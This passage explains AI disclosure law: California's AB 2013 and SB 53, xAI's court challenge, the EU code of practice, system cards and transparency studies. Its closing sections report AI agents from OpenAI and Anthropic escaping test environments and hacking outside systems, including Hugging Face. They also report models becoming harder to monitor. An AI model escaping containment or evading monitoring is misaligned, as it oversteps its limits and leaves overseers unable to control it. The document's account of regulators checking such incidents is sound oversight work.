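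He did accept the questions about what happens when Gemini retrieves an article to answer a user, since the chatbot had presumably used Like Company's articles this way. The public summary would not have helped there either, because its compulsory fields do not cover material that a model only retrieves. The Court does not have to follow his advice, and usually rules some months after an opinion.

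## California's training-data law, which came without a template

California and the EU both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but only the EU has given them a form to fill in. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the EU could fine anyone.

### What the law requires

AB 2013 covers free and paid generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if developers have offered them to Californians since the start of 2022. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law applies to companies of any size and has no general exemption for open models. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

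The statute, which Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* reprints, requires a "high-level summary of the datasets" covering at least 12 items. Six of these are essentially yes-or-no questions:

- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone
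- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- whether it used synthetic data

The other six are the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the number of data points, their types, the period of collection, and the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

The legislature did not define "high-level". It let developers give the number of data points "in general ranges" without limiting how wide a range could be. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, wanted consumers to "better evaluate if they have confidence" in an AI system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. That aim doesn't establish how much detail developers should disclose, because a person choosing a chatbot needs much less than an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her drawings. Popular AI points out that the illustrator may get the name of a dataset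 and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

The statute also sets no penalty. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses that break other laws. The California Department of Justice has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013. In *Countdown to 2026*, the lawyer Andrew Folks warned businesses about private lawsuits too. But a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, which would be hard to show for someone whose only complaint is a vague summary.

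### Law firms and early filers fill the gap

Lawyers began writing forms before the law took effect. In August 2025, the law firm Weil (2025) published a draft questionnaire to help companies work out whether AB 2013 covered them and what to disclose. By November, the firm's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) offered a revised questionnaire, a template for the public document and, on request, sample disclosures.

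The first large companies to publish may have had more influence. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that many developers seemed to have been waiting for "guideposts" from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicts that these developers will base their own documents on those guideposts. US companies wrote their risk factors in much the same way, working from what others had already filed.

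Not every company copied the format. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, divided its answers among six questions on a help page called *AI Models and Training Data*, but this did not make them more specific. Under *How was your training data acquired?*, QuillBot says it downloaded public datasets from "websites that host training data", without naming a website or a dataset.

### The first disclosures

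OpenAI's document, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Goodwin found that it touches on each of the 12 items. Anthropic's is longer and more structured. The writer Tyler Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* He thinks it may be the best among its peers, but he is very critical of it.

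| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data; data from partners, users, trainers and researchers; synthetic data | Mainly public web data and data bought from third parties |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Period of collection | About 2018 to the present | Varies by model; see each model's system card |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
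| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it | Datasets "may include" it, if the web pages or acquired data do |

Some of OpenAI's answers repeat the statute's wording, so a reader who knows what the law requires learns almost nothing from them. Developers must disclose whether their data includes personal information and aggregate consumer information, as defined in another section of the state's code. OpenAI answers that some of its data "may include" both, and cites the same section. Similarly, it writes that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain".

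OpenAI's list of sources also largely repeats a sentence from a system card it published in 2025. Both mention information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades developers on transparency, had already scored that sentence zero as an explanation of how OpenAI acquires its data, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

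Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, which provide the relevant details for some models but not others. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that the card for Claude 4 gives March 2025 as the cut-off for public web data and lists other sources, including paid contractors. Johnston found no collection period in the card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Whether the law requires anything better

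Johnston argues that Anthropic wrote its document to be "maximally vague". He also ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Whether AI wrote the text matters less than whether anyone at Anthropic checked it against the company's data. More tellingly, Johnston gave Claude the statute and asked it to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company, assuming standard industry practice. The results resembled Anthropic's document and included nearly identical phrases. The experiment was informal, but it is a good test for boilerplate because Claude had no real company to describe.

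The developers' best defence is that they provided the high-level summary the legislature asked for. PYMNTS, a news site covering digital business, notes that the law gives no guidance on where adequate disclosure ends and the exposure of trade secrets begins. It cites Goodwin's explanation that companies see how they choose and treat training data as core intellectual capital, and fear that competitors could infer their methods from a detailed account. Johnston accepts that companies have competitive reasons to hide their exact sources. He also thinks the legislature required some of the wrong information, since developers must disclose when data was first used but nothing about dangerous material, such as information on biological weapons.

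Trade secrecy is a reasonable defence for withholding the names of datasets, but it doesn't justify answering "may" to a yes-or-no question. No competitor could copy Claude after learning that its training data includes copyrighted books, and lawsuits had already revealed that Anthropic downloaded pirated ones. Trade secrecy doesn't explain "billions of tokens" either. "Trillions" would have been just as general and much closer to the truth, as Anthropic's EU documents later showed.

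### What the EU form added

OpenAI disclosed more in its EU summaries, for which it had an official form to complete, than in its California document. The table compares the California document with the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Subject | California document | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All of OpenAI's public systems | One model and its later versions |
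| Amount of data | Trillions of tokens in total | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl |
| Named crawler | None | GPTBot |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |
| Newest data | Collection continues | 6 August 2026 |
| Source of synthetic data | Not given | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
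| Websites crawled | None | Kinds of site, but no names |

The two starting dates are hard to reconcile. The EU date, March 2013, is more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so it probably covers pages that somebody else collected. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the period in which "the data in the datasets were collected", whoever collected them. OpenAI's California document answers more narrowly, giving the year when OpenAI itself started collecting data.

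California's list covers a few things that the EU's form does not, such as the date of first use. But the EU summary is more specific on most subjects.

Anthropic's documents differ even more. Johnston had complained that its California disclosure left out books, although the company had hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discloses, in the EU form's row for other sources, that some data came from "acquired physical texts". The company also ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Johnston had suspected that Anthropic was leaving out audio as well. The EU summary marks audio as not applicable for this model but lists speech-to-text models among the sources of synthetic data, so transcripts of recordings may have been used in training.

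The form doesn't fully explain why the EU summaries are more informative than the California documents. The EU can impose large fines for a poor summary, and the companies wrote the EU summaries months later. Each EU summary also covers a particular model or family, whereas the California documents cover everything at once. But the fines apply to every field in the EU form, and the quality of the answers still varies with the type of field. OpenAI and Anthropic gave clear answers where they had to tick a size band or name a crawler, but wrote generalities where they had to summarize the main domain names. Anthropic's answer, for example, mentions "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which cover much of the internet.

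Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, names no dataset even in the field for large public datasets, which it fills with "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A US copyright lawsuit had already produced more detail. In a joint court filing with Google (2025), the plaintiffs stated that testimony had revealed Google's use of Common Crawl and FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for models including Gemini. The filing predates Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't prove that Google trained that model on the same data, but it suggests why a copyright holder might rely more on a lawsuit than on a disclosure form.

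### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it, on three constitutional grounds.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. xAI argued that its trade secrets are property, and that publishing them would destroy their value. It listed as trade secrets the sources of its datasets, their sizes, the types of data and how the data serves its models' purpose, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

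xAI argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about its models. It also argued that the exemptions for security and military systems were viewpoint discrimination, because they treat some training data as important enough to keep secret.

xAI also argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague because developers can't tell how to comply, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. This is in tension with its trade-secret argument, since it is hard for xAI to show that the law requires it to disclose trade secrets if it can't tell what the law requires. The two arguments are compatible only if the danger is that the state will later interpret the law strictly.

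On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI could sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). He also acknowledged that datasets could be trade secrets (JD Supra, *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*), but xAI had to show that its own information qualified. He wrote that it had instead relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

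On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political or artistic speech. Extracts from his order on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) show his reasoning. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, has allowed states to require information that helps people in a transaction, even if the information isn't itself an offer to sell. AB 2013 helps people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. The court that struck down part of the conflict minerals rule objected to a label that made companies condemn their own products, and AB 2013 doesn't require companies to do that.

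*When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the court did not rule that the law is constitutional. Bernal even wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but to block the law at this stage, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does, and developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

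Lawyers who filed a brief supporting California argue in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that if xAI wins on free speech grounds, the decision would become a "roadmap" for challenging every state law on AI transparency.

### Do other companies' disclosures weaken xAI's case?

California could cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as evidence against xAI's trade-secret claim. If two competitors can comply by describing their training data in general terms, the law does not seem to force anyone to publish a secret.

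This argument is persuasive if general terms are enough to comply with the law. Popular AI describes xAI's own published California disclosure as naming broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material, and a competitor could not learn much from those.

The argument is weaker if the state can demand more. California has not confirmed that OpenAI's five paragraphs comply, so they may show only what a company can publish without immediate trouble. OpenAI's willingness to describe its data also doesn't prove that xAI's data contains no secrets. xAI argued in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

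xAI's EU summaries may be better evidence against it. The AI Accountability Lab has graded two of them, for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. The EU form's fields overlap with the facts that xAI described to Bernal as secrets, and a company can't keep secret what it has already published. But xAI had published no EU summary when he ruled, and appeals courts normally consider only the evidence that the trial judge had.

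California's lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This argument is strongest if vague documents satisfy the law, which creates a problem for the law's supporters. If the state wins on that basis, it will find it harder to tell OpenAI later that five paragraphs were too few. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question the state could have answered with a template if it had written one.

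California dealt with secrecy more directly in SB 53, a law on safety disclosures that lets developers of advanced AI redact trade secrets from their public documents. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as a safety valve that reduces the risk of claims like xAI's, though it may also make the documents less informative.

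## The EU code of practice and developers' safety documents

SB 53 is one of a newer group of laws that require developers to document how they test and control their models, not only the data they trained them on. The EU AI Act contains two such duties, and both leave much unspecified.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including an account of how they trained and tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. They must also give a shorter set of facts to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. Annex XI lists the topics to document for the authorities, including the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. Annex XII lists the topics for downstream providers, mostly what the model can do and how to connect it to other software. Open-source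 models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission gives loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical or biological incidents as examples of such risks. The annexes name topics, but Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is too much.

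The Act left these details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the code can use it to show it complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About a thousand companies, researchers, copyright holders and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, then the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

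The first drafts of the code listed what providers had to document in a long table, which the third draft turned into a form. The drafters also shortened the list of risks that every provider must assess. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, only four risks were on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers still have to consider whether their model poses other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over those. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at the treatment of risks to reliable information.

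Two other campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access. Model providers got their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Dozens of European companies called for a two-year pause in the Act.

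The unequal access was real but partly justified, because only the providers knew what records they kept. Still, developers would not have written the final text alone, since it makes them pay for outside testing in many cases and give raw test samples to a regulator. Their influence is easier to see in the structure of the safety chapter. Before the drafting began, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework that set the company's own danger thresholds and promised stronger safeguards for models that reached them. The code adopts the same structure. Edelman described a similar process, but here the borrowing happened before the rules were finished.

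By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. xAI's trade-secret argument against California's law would be weaker against the code, because the transparency chapter doesn't require providers to publish their documentation.

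### The Model Documentation Form

The code's transparency chapter fills in the requirements of Article 53 with a template, the Model Documentation Form. The form marks each field with its intended readers: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

| Part of the form | What the provider records | Do downstream providers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | Mostly |
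| Model properties | Architecture, size, types of input and output | Yes, except the detailed design |
| Distribution and licence | Where customers can get the model, and on what terms | Mostly |
| Use | Intended and prohibited uses, technical requirements | Yes |
| Training process | Main steps, design choices and the reasons for them | No |
| Data | Types, sources, selection, cleaning, checks for bias | Types, sources and cleaning only |
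| Computing power | Training time and number of calculations | No |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computing power needed to run the model | No |

The authorities receive their part only if they request it and explain why they need it. The public has no right to any of the form, although the code encourages providers to consider publishing parts of it. Providers must keep each version for ten years, so long after a model's release an investigator could still find out what the company had written about it.

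Many fields on the form take a tick or a number. For those that need prose, the form recommends a length, from about 20 words for the architecture to a few hundred for the more complicated subjects. This should prevent the growth that made risk factor sections in US annual reports so much less useful, but a recommended length doesn't make an answer specific. In 200 words on bias, one provider could describe its commitment to fairness and careful screening, while another could name the groups it checked, the test it used and what it removed. Only the AI Office or a national authority would see the difference, and only after requesting the form.

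Downstream providers get enough information to connect a model to their software and follow its licence, but less about whether it suits their customers. They should at least receive the types and sources of the training data, which some of the vendors selling to US cities did not know. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the certification company Nemko suggests that companies check what documentation and evidence about risks their suppliers give them.

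### The safety framework and the model report

The safety chapter fills in Article 55 with two main documents. The first is the safety and security framework, which describes how the provider manages risk across all its most capable models. The provider defines "tiers" of risk, usually by what a model can do. One tier might begin when a model can substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework must explain which safeguards each tier requires, when the provider will test whether a model has reached it, who in the company is responsible, and when the provider expects to build a model that reaches the next tier.

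The second is the model report, which applies the framework to one model. The provider normally sends it to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. Its main parts are:

- a description of the model, including how it behaves and how people are likely to use it
- the reasons for releasing it, with the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the risks the provider identified, how it tested for them, and the results
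- the safeguards, and how they might fail
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none

For each relevant test, the provider must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. This is one of the best requirements in any AI documentation template, because a company can't meet it with general phrases. An AI Office scientist who reads five attempts at a hacking task can see whether the model failed because the task was hard or because the test was broken. Five examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but the office can request more.

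Boilerplate is most likely in the reasons a provider gives for releasing a model. A provider might write only that extensive testing showed the risk to be acceptable. A more useful answer, invented here as an example, would be that novices using the model completed 31 per cent of the steps in a laboratory trial, against 27 per cent without it, and that the provider would reconsider the release if the gap exceeded 15 percentage points. The code calls for detail closer to the second answer, but the provider chooses the threshold, and another provider could set it at 30 points.

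Martino Lena makes a similar criticism. She writes that the code specifies the steps at which providers must disclose something but leaves them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where the code requires a justification, providers have discretion over what counts as an adequate one.

The AI Office receives both documents, along with reports of serious incidents. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details. The table compares these documents with the ones outsiders can read.

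| Document | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Authorities on request; downstream providers get part | No |
| EU safety framework | AI Office | A summary, if needed to manage risk |
| EU model report | AI Office | A summary, if needed to manage risk |
| EU serious-incident report | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No |
| System card | Anyone | Yes |
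| California safety framework | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
| California transparency report | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
| California summary of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | No |

### System cards

OpenAI helped establish the system card, a long safety report that accompanies a new model, when it published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Two years later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages. A typical card covers tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it deceives its users, and how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. It often includes results from outside testers.

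Developers invented the system card, and at first nobody could require them to write one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a card until several weeks later, and that card was only a few pages long. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Each company also chooses its own tests and headings, so readers can seldom compare different companies' models on the same danger.

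The longer cards are still far more specific than most of the documents that AI developers write to meet a legal duty. Martino Lena takes two of her examples from the card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model. OpenAI tested whether the model could carry out dangerous tasks, but the model sometimes refused to try, which left testers unsure whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger but avoids missing it. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's training to behave well, and wrote that it would accept no further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning.

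Her objection is that a card presents such choices as if they were technical. Whether to release a model that is harder to monitor is a judgement about acceptable risk, which better science alone can't settle. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make these judgements. Each developer would have to record what it decided and why, and the office could then see which company is an outlier. A fixed list would at least show which developers had left a decision out, though developers might give stock answers, as people do on most forms. Her own examples come from public documents, so some of the information is already available, though finding it takes patience.

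### What California requires

SB 53 made part of this practice compulsory from 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties.

Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework covering subjects listed in the law, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model from theft, and how it responds to incidents. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. With each new or substantially changed model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. The developer can include this report in a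 system card, so companies that already wrote long cards had little new to do.

The law fixes the subjects but sets no threshold, test or minimum level of detail. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies therefore have a reason to be careful about what they promise, because committing to a particular safeguard at a particular threshold creates much more legal risk than committing to "appropriate" safeguards.

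In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's published framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently over long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. The Midas Project could make this complaint only because the framework was fairly specific, so a company's lawyers might well conclude that the next version should be vaguer.

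Some of the most important information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The public can't obtain these summaries and reports through a records request.

### How much the public documents contain

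The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, gives each developer a score out of 100, with one point for each fact it discloses about its main model. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. An average of 40 is low, but the fall is partly due to the researchers changing many of the questions and adding new companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

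*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) measured more directly how completely developers document their tests. The researchers first read the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They then built a scoring scheme of 23 subsections, giving the most weight to safety tests and critical risks, and used AI models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, and most others scored below 60 per cent. The documents lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety.

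xAI is therefore near the top in one study and joint last in the other. The studies examined different things, since the index asks many questions about data, labour and computing power, while the atlas gives nearly half its weight to safety. The atlas also measures completeness, so a card can do well without showing whether the tests were any good. And since AI models did the scoring, for less than $3 in total, its figures are better for finding gaps than for ranking companies.

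Another study from 2025, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports developers published with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. Developers' reporting on bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar subjects was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and the environment it had worsened over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But they can't measure a company's energy use or the wages it paid, so the developer's own document is the only source for those.

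Researchers have also written a template for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. STREAM, a three-page form published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, covers what a test measured, how the developer ran it, how people performed on the same questions, and what result would have changed the developer's decision. The last item is particularly useful because a developer that has to name that result in advance can't easily explain away a bad one. No law requires developers to use STREAM, and it covers only one kind of risk.

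### TechOps and the problem of long forms

The AI Act separately requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or as safety components, to document the systems' purpose, design, data, testing and risk management (Article 11 and Annex IV). In August 2025 there was no official form for this. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley et al., 2025) provides three free templates, for data, models and finished applications. The templates refer to one another, so the team that knows the data can document it once.

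They completed one example of each template. The data template describes a set of skin-tone labels for customers' photographs, and a reader can quickly see that most of the customers are light-skinned. The model template covers software that finds the outline of a person in a photograph. According to the template, the software works equally well across genders and skin tones but slightly less well for some body shapes, and even its largest average error is smaller than a trained person's with a tape measure. A developer who plans to recommend clothes sizes learns from this what to test next. The third example covers a system that monitors construction sites for unsafe behaviour.

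The researchers interviewed 15 people about the templates, mostly developers and researchers but also two lawyers. The 13 non-lawyers were all largely unaware of what the Act required them to document. Eight people worried about entering the same information in several places, and seven thought that templates covering every stage of a system's life would overwhelm someone who worked on only one stage. Some developers didn't see why they should record technical settings, and one pointed out that it is hard to predict how others will misuse a system. Others were unsure how much they could write without revealing trade secrets.

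Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates three times in response. They added explanations of the law, examples, and colour-coding for information that an author can take from another template. They also designed the templates so that software can fill in much of the content, because developers said they would mainly record what their tools generated automatically. Automatic entry suits factual fields, such as a dataset's version, better than questions about unsafe uses.

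The interviews show that people find the TechOps templates understandable, and in some cases easier to follow than datasheets. They don't support the paper's larger claim that completed templates are enough to certify compliance. No regulator or certifier assessed a completed template, and the researchers didn't measure whether people who used TechOps wrote better documentation than people who didn't. The researchers also recruited some participants through earlier participants' contacts.

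The Commission is drafting an official form for a related duty, under which some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has published a draft, which is open for comment until January 2027, and invited organisations to test it. The duty applies from December 2027, which leaves time to change fields that produce useless answers.

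### What the AI Office asked in August 2026

The safety questions in the AI Office's first formal requests help test whether developers' documents gave the regulator the information it needed. Euractiv reported that the office asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

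All these subjects belong in the code's framework or model report, so a signatory that had completed both documents well should already have answered many of the questions. The requests could mean that some developers had not sent their documents, that the documents were too vague, that the office wanted to check what it had read, or that it was writing to companies that had not signed the code. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the office hadn't written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. This suggests that the office got some of the information the documents were supposed to provide by talking to developers instead.

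Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that the office assumed in its requests that providers had already drafted their documentation and had either signed the code or complied in another way.

More direct evidence comes from two developers. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which gives a fuller account of the Euronews report, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

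Neither account describes what was missing, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a formal request is only a preliminary step before a possible investigation. Still, this is a rare case of a regulator reading what developers had chosen to disclose, finding it inadequate and using a legal power to get more. In most of the earlier cases, nobody with such a power seems to have read the documents closely enough to object.

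Incident reporting depends on the developer. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May. The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, but these are of little use if the regulator doesn't know an incident has happened.

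### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies may have a defence because the incidents happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the start of its use. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

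The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. According to Bot Mutiny, however, an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agent had hacked and which has customers in the EU.

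These two positions are easier to reconcile if the developer later releases the model, because it must then be able to show that it managed the risks during development. Its conduct in testing therefore matters even if the regulator couldn't intervene at the time. This doesn't help much with a model that is never released. The Act's exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the definition of that phrase describes a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't naturally describe an escape. The companies' reading fits the text better, while the Commission's fits the purpose of Article 55, which is meant to cover risks including loss of control, and that can happen before release.

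The dispute affects which documents exist when an incident happens. A model report is due at release, so there may not be one if a model escapes during testing. The framework should exist earlier, and it covers in general terms how the company contains and secures its models. If Scannell is right, the AI Office may have to rely on that framework and whatever else the developer chooses to share.

### Checking what developers write

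If the Act does apply, the Commission can evaluate a model as well as read the developer's documents about it. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also restrict or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how it can appoint independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). But the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Act, unlike the EU's laws on large online platforms, generally gives the Commission no direct power to interview staff or inspect premises. An evaluation can show what a model does but not whether the company has followed its own security procedures, so the office depends heavily on documents to check that.

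Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. The random samples in the model report would be a good place to start, since the office could run the same test and compare the results.

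By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had disclosed in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission did not name the reports, so the card may not have prompted the question. But the card's specific public admission gave a regulator something to ask about, which a sentence about OpenAI's commitment to robust monitoring would not have done.
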